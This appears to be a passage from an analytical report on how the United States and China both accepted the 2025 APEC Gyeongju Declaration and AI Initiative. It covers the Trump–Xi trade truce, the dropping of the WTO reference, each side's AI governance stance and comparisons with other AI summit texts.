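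Some evidence suggests that the adopted statement may have begun as a separate text on jobs, not as China's AI proposal. APEC's account of the proposal, as relayed by EconoTimes, does not mention employment, which is the statement's main subject. The leaders also assigned the follow-up work to APEC's Human Resource Development Working Group rather than its Digital Economy Steering Group. Neither Xinhua nor the statement itself connects the statement with China's proposal, so the link is plausible but unproven. If the statement did begin as China's AI text, the language on safe and trusted development was dropped. The adopted version does not mention any risks from technology, and its only reference to safety is "occupational safety and health".

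## How did the United States and China come to accept the same text?

Officials finished the Gyeongju Declaration at about 7:30 on the morning the leaders adopted it. Two days earlier, Trump and Xi had agreed on a truce in their trade conflict, but members were still arguing over the wording, mostly about trade.

### From 29 October to 1 November

About a week before the foreign and trade ministers opened their two-day meeting on 29 October, South Korea's foreign minister, Cho Hyun, warned that members were still debating "whether to include language emphasising free trade", according to The Vibes' *APEC leaders race to avoid repeat of 2018 deadlock*. Trump was in South Korea the week of the meeting, and he and Lee announced a deal that would lower American tariffs in return for Korean investment in the United States, Reuters reported.

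Trump met Xi in Busan on 30 October. The table sets out the main terms of their truce, as given in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). This is the American account, so China might describe the terms differently.

| Subject | What China would do | What the United States would do |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | Suspend the retaliatory tariffs announced since 4 March | Cut the fentanyl duty by 10 percentage points, and keep the higher "reciprocal" tariffs suspended until 10 November 2026 |
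| Export controls | Suspend the controls announced on 9 October, and license exports of rare earths and several other minerals | Suspend for a year a rule extending its controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies |
| Shipping | Lift its retaliatory measures and sanctions | Suspend for a year its measures against Chinese shipbuilding |
| Semiconductors | End its investigations of American chip companies | Nothing listed |
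| Soybeans | Buy 12 million tonnes by the end of 2025, then 25 million a year until 2028 | Nothing listed |

The cut lowered the duties added to Chinese goods in 2025 from 30% to 20%, and the extra 100% that Trump had threatened for 1 November did not take effect. South Korea could also benefit, because the promise to lift shipping sanctions appears to cover the Hanwha Ocean units that China had penalised two weeks earlier. The White House listed nothing about AI models, AI rules or the WTO.

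Trump left for Washington the same day, and Bessent represented him at the summit. That afternoon the ministers finished their meeting without a statement. Jiji Press attributed this to differences over free trade and "artificial intelligence management". According to Asia Business Daily's *Foreign Minister Cho Hyun* (2025), Cho told reporters that the leaders' declaration was "very close", but that many members were still negotiating and he could not predict the result.

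On 31 October, the first day of the summit, Xi called on members to strengthen "the multilateral trading system with the WTO at its core" (Teo, *Apec leaders avoid controversy, pledging to deepen cooperation*, 2025). Negotiators hoped to finish the ministers' statement by midnight but missed that deadline too. They reached a working-level agreement around 7:30 the next morning (Asia Business Daily, *AMM Joint Statement Reached*, 2025). Korea Economic Daily's *Trade and investment lead Asia-Pacific prosperity* gives the same time for the leaders' declaration, so officials probably settled the two texts as a package.

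Lee confirmed at his closing press conference that the text had been ready only that morning. Financial News reported him as saying that members had disagreed over wording, mainly on trade and investment. In Korea Economic Daily's version of his remarks, the biggest issue was "whether to have a chapter on trade and investment" at all. That is a much larger dispute than one over a sentence on the WTO, because it means at least one member, which Lee did not name, was prepared to leave out APEC's original subject.

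### The WTO sentence

In the Machu Picchu Declaration of 2024, the leaders reaffirmed their "support for the rules-based multilateral trading system, with the WTO at its core". They also promised to work towards WTO reform and recalled a commitment to seek a fully working system for settling trade disputes. The United States, then under President Joe Biden, accepted all of this, although it had blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body for years.

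The Gyeongju leaders dropped the whole passage. Jiji Press' *APEC Leaders Adopt Declaration without WTO Reference* (2025) reports that the omission was "apparently" due to "strong opposition from the United States". Korea Economic Daily also presents American opposition as an interpretation. Neither account includes public confirmation from an American official, but such opposition fits the administration's record. According to Teo, Trump's officials have opposed references to free trade in APEC declarations, while China has championed them.

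The leaders replaced the mention of the WTO with sentences on "resilience and benefits for all" and the "various discussions" about global trade. Supporters and critics of the WTO could both accept these sentences because the leaders did not say which discussions they meant or what cooperation on trade should achieve. They kept one phrase from 2024, a promise to pursue regional economic integration "in a manner that is market-driven".

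Members moved the language on the WTO to the APEC ministers' statement. The ministers called the WTO important and useful, said it needed "meaningful, necessary and comprehensive reform", and supported a successful WTO ministerial conference in 2026. This is weaker than the 2024 sentence because the ministers did not pledge support for the trading system or place the WTO at its core. Their paragraphs on the WTO also do not mention dispute settlement.

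The compromise let the United States keep the WTO out of the text issued in its president's name, while the WTO's supporters kept it in another APEC document. Washington had accepted that document too, so it can't have objected to every mention of the organisation. China gave up more than the United States, since Xi had asked for the missing words only the day before.

### What each government wanted on AI

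In 2025, the United States promoted American AI abroad and opposed international rules for AI. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, presented both positions to an APEC audience in Incheon on 5 August. In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* (Kratsios, 2025), he described a new programme to export complete packages of chips, servers, cloud services, models and applications. The government could help customers pay through loans, guarantees and equity investments. He told APEC members that they could follow "the European model of fear and overregulation" or make a deal with the United States. He said progress came from "sovereignty and independence, not global governance and technocratic control".

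He was blunter at the United Nations in September. "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control," he said, and extended this to "global governance of AI", according to Axios (2025). He also dismissed concern about existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity, as an "ideological fixation", according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the American think tank CSIS. But Washington did want its own rules to spread. CSIS notes that Trump's executive order on AI exports aimed at worldwide adoption of American standards and governance models as well as American technology.

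China wanted a new international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. In *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping at Session II*, Xi (2025) said in Gyeongju that it could provide "public goods on AI" through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. He said that AI should be "beneficial, safe and fair" and that China was ready to help APEC members improve AI literacy and narrow the "digital and AI divide". He also called for cooperation on open-source technology.

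The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada described Xi's proposal as a body "to regulate" AI, with headquarters in Shanghai. Xi himself described it more broadly, with rules as one of three tasks. *President Xi Jinping Continues to Attend the 32nd APEC Economic Leaders’ Meeting* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, omits governance rules from its summary of the speech and mentions only the public goods.

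Xi gave this speech on the morning of 1 November, after officials had finished the declaration, so they did not leave his organisation out in response to the speech. China had first proposed the organisation in July, so its diplomats could have raised it earlier in the APEC talks, but there is no public evidence that they did.

### What each could accept

No drafts of the AI paragraph are public. The table below is an inference from the two governments' stated positions and the adopted texts.

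| What the leaders adopted | Why Washington could accept it | Why Beijing could accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement of "different approaches" to AI policy | It creates no common rules | It implies no criticism of China's rules |
| Investment in data centres, networks and power | American companies want to sell the equipment and services | Chinese companies can compete for the same business |
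| Training and AI literacy | Trained users are potential customers for American AI | Xi was offering help with AI literacy |
| Benefits of AI for all | Nobody has to transfer money or technology | Xi spoke of the "well-being of the entire humanity" |
| Security and trustworthiness | There is no standard to meet and no inspector | Xi wanted AI to be safe |
| Complementing the work of "appropriate specialized international organizations" | The leaders name no organisation | It leaves room for the United Nations and for Xi's proposed body |

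The word "security" may have helped both countries accept the text, because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and a Chinese official could read the English as covering both. Japanese has a similar overlap, and Jiji Press reported in English that the leaders had called for efforts to enhance the "safety" of AI, although the leaders had not used that word.

The two governments could also accept the clause endorsing investment for competing commercial reasons, because the leaders did not say whose technology APEC members should buy. Kratsios wanted members to build on American infrastructure, while China was interested in open-source cooperation, which would give them an alternative.

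### Was it the first AI agreement to include both powers?

Like the 2019 G20 principles, the Bletchley Declaration counts against South Korea's claim to the first summit-level AI agreement that includes both the United States and China. Those two countries, 26 others and the European Union adopted the declaration at a summit on AI safety in Britain on 1 November 2023, exactly two years before the Gyeongju text.

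| Text | United States | China | Risks and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| G20 AI Principles, June 2019 | Accepted | Accepted | Voluntary principles, including safety and accountability |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Accepted | Accepted | Warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models |
| Paris AI summit statement, February 2025 | Refused | Accepted | Support for more coordination of international AI governance |
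| APEC AI Initiative, November 2025 | Accepted | Accepted | No specific AI risks and no rules |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Accepted | Accepted | Voluntary support for "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" |

One could defend the Korean claim by reading "summit-level" strictly. Biden and Xi did not attend the Bletchley summit, and the G20 leaders welcomed principles that their ministers had written, whereas the APEC leaders issued the AI Initiative in their own names. But Trump attended the G20 summit in Osaka and missed the APEC leaders' meeting in Gyeongju. South Korea had made a similar claim in August, when the digital and AI ministers met. Asia Business Daily's *Adoption of Asia-Pacific AI and Digital Ministerial Declaration for Sustainable Growth* presented the ministers' statement as an agreement on AI policy between major powers including the United States and China.

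The comparison with Paris is more favourable to South Korea. In February 2025 the Trump administration refused a non-binding statement that China and about 60 other signatories accepted, and Vice President J.D. Vance warned at the summit against excessive regulation. Nine months later, it accepted a text on AI alongside China. This was a real change from Paris, although the APEC leaders asked for much less than the Paris signatories had, and for nothing on governance.

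### Why both accepted

The truce explains the timing of the agreement better than its wording. Financial News reported that the Trump-Xi meeting helped avert a clash over the declaration, and other APEC meetings fit that account. APEC's trade ministers agreed on a statement just after the Geneva truce in May, and its digital ministers did so in August, when relations were calm. In 2018, when APEC's leaders failed to agree on a declaration, the two countries had no truce. But good relations between Trump and Xi were not enough, since the ministers in Gyeongju ended their meeting without a statement on the day of the truce and officials needed two more nights to finish.

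Voluntary wording was probably necessary, given what Kratsios had said about centralised control, but it was not sufficient. China rejected the Port Moresby draft and the United States rejected the Paris statement, although both texts were non-binding, because governments care about what they appear to endorse even when they have no legal duty to act on it. At the New Delhi summit, Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, repeated that the United States rejected global governance of AI and said that AI governance "must be local". The United States and China then both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the text contained no concrete commitments.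 The US administration was evidently willing to sign general statements about trustworthy AI while opposing international control of it.

South Korea's part is harder to measure, because much of the evidence comes from South Korea. Smart City Korea's *APEC 경주선언 채택* (2025) reports the presidential office's statement that it held 14 ministerial-level meetings during the year and negotiated through the night, mediating between members including the United States, China, Japan and Russia. The Star's *Apec adopts joint statement on trade as tariffs overshadow meeting* (2025) gives this account some support, reporting that other members' diplomats said in May that the Korean trade minister, Cheong In-kyo, had pushed hard for consensus. South Korea also made the AI plan easier to accept by leading the work for months and paying for the new centre itself.

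Still, a chair can only find wording that members will accept. Heo Yoon, a professor of international trade at Sogang University in Seoul, told Reuters that members had acknowledged, at least to some degree, that restoring a free trade order based on the WTO would be difficult. He also thought few countries believed in a new trade order without the United States. If he is right, the declaration passed partly because the WTO's supporters decided that a text without the WTO was better than no text.

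AI seems to have been easier to agree on than trade. Lee named trade as the main dispute, and The Korea Times' *APEC leaders adopt Gyeongju Declaration for renewed regional cooperation* (2025) also attributes the prolonged talks to the wording on trade and investment. Members had already settled much of the language on AI in August. Washington and Beijing had also agreed before on the main subject, AI capacity building, when the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on it in July 2024 with American support.

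But members did disagree about AI, as Jiji Press reported a split over "artificial intelligence management". *APEC AI ministerial meeting reaches joint statement in welcome sign* (Yoo, 2025) reports that they had also differed in August, over what the Korean minister in the chair called "some expressions". Neither report identifies the wording or the members concerned. In August the APEC digital ministers had emphasised "robust policy and risk management strategies" against digital threats. The leaders did not repeat this, and the foreign and trade ministers wrote two paragraphs on AI without mentioning risk or safety. Members may have resolved their dispute over managing AI by leaving the subject out, which would mean that they found it easier to agree on spreading AI than on controlling it.

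### The same differences in Shenzhen

The 2026 summit helps test these explanations because several conditions had changed. China chaired it, Trump attended, and he and Xi were on good enough terms to hold a three-way meeting with President Vladimir Putin of Russia. If the 2025 declaration left out the WTO only because of a tense week or a cautious host, China had strong reason to restore the reference in 2026.

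Jiji Press' *APEC Leaders Omit WTO Role in Declaration for 2nd Straight Year* (2026) reports that the leaders mentioned neither the WTO nor the multilateral trading system for the second year running. Xi again spoke in favour of free and open trade, and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for active engagement in WTO reform. China controlled the draft but still needed consensus and could not restore the reference, so the omission in Gyeongju was not a failure peculiar to South Korea.

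Trump and Xi also continued to disagree about AI rules. On 19 November, Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He accepted that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on preventing AI security risks and keeping the technology under human control. China's foreign ministry said Trump also called for cooperation on superintelligence, but it described no specific safety mechanism that the two had agreed on.
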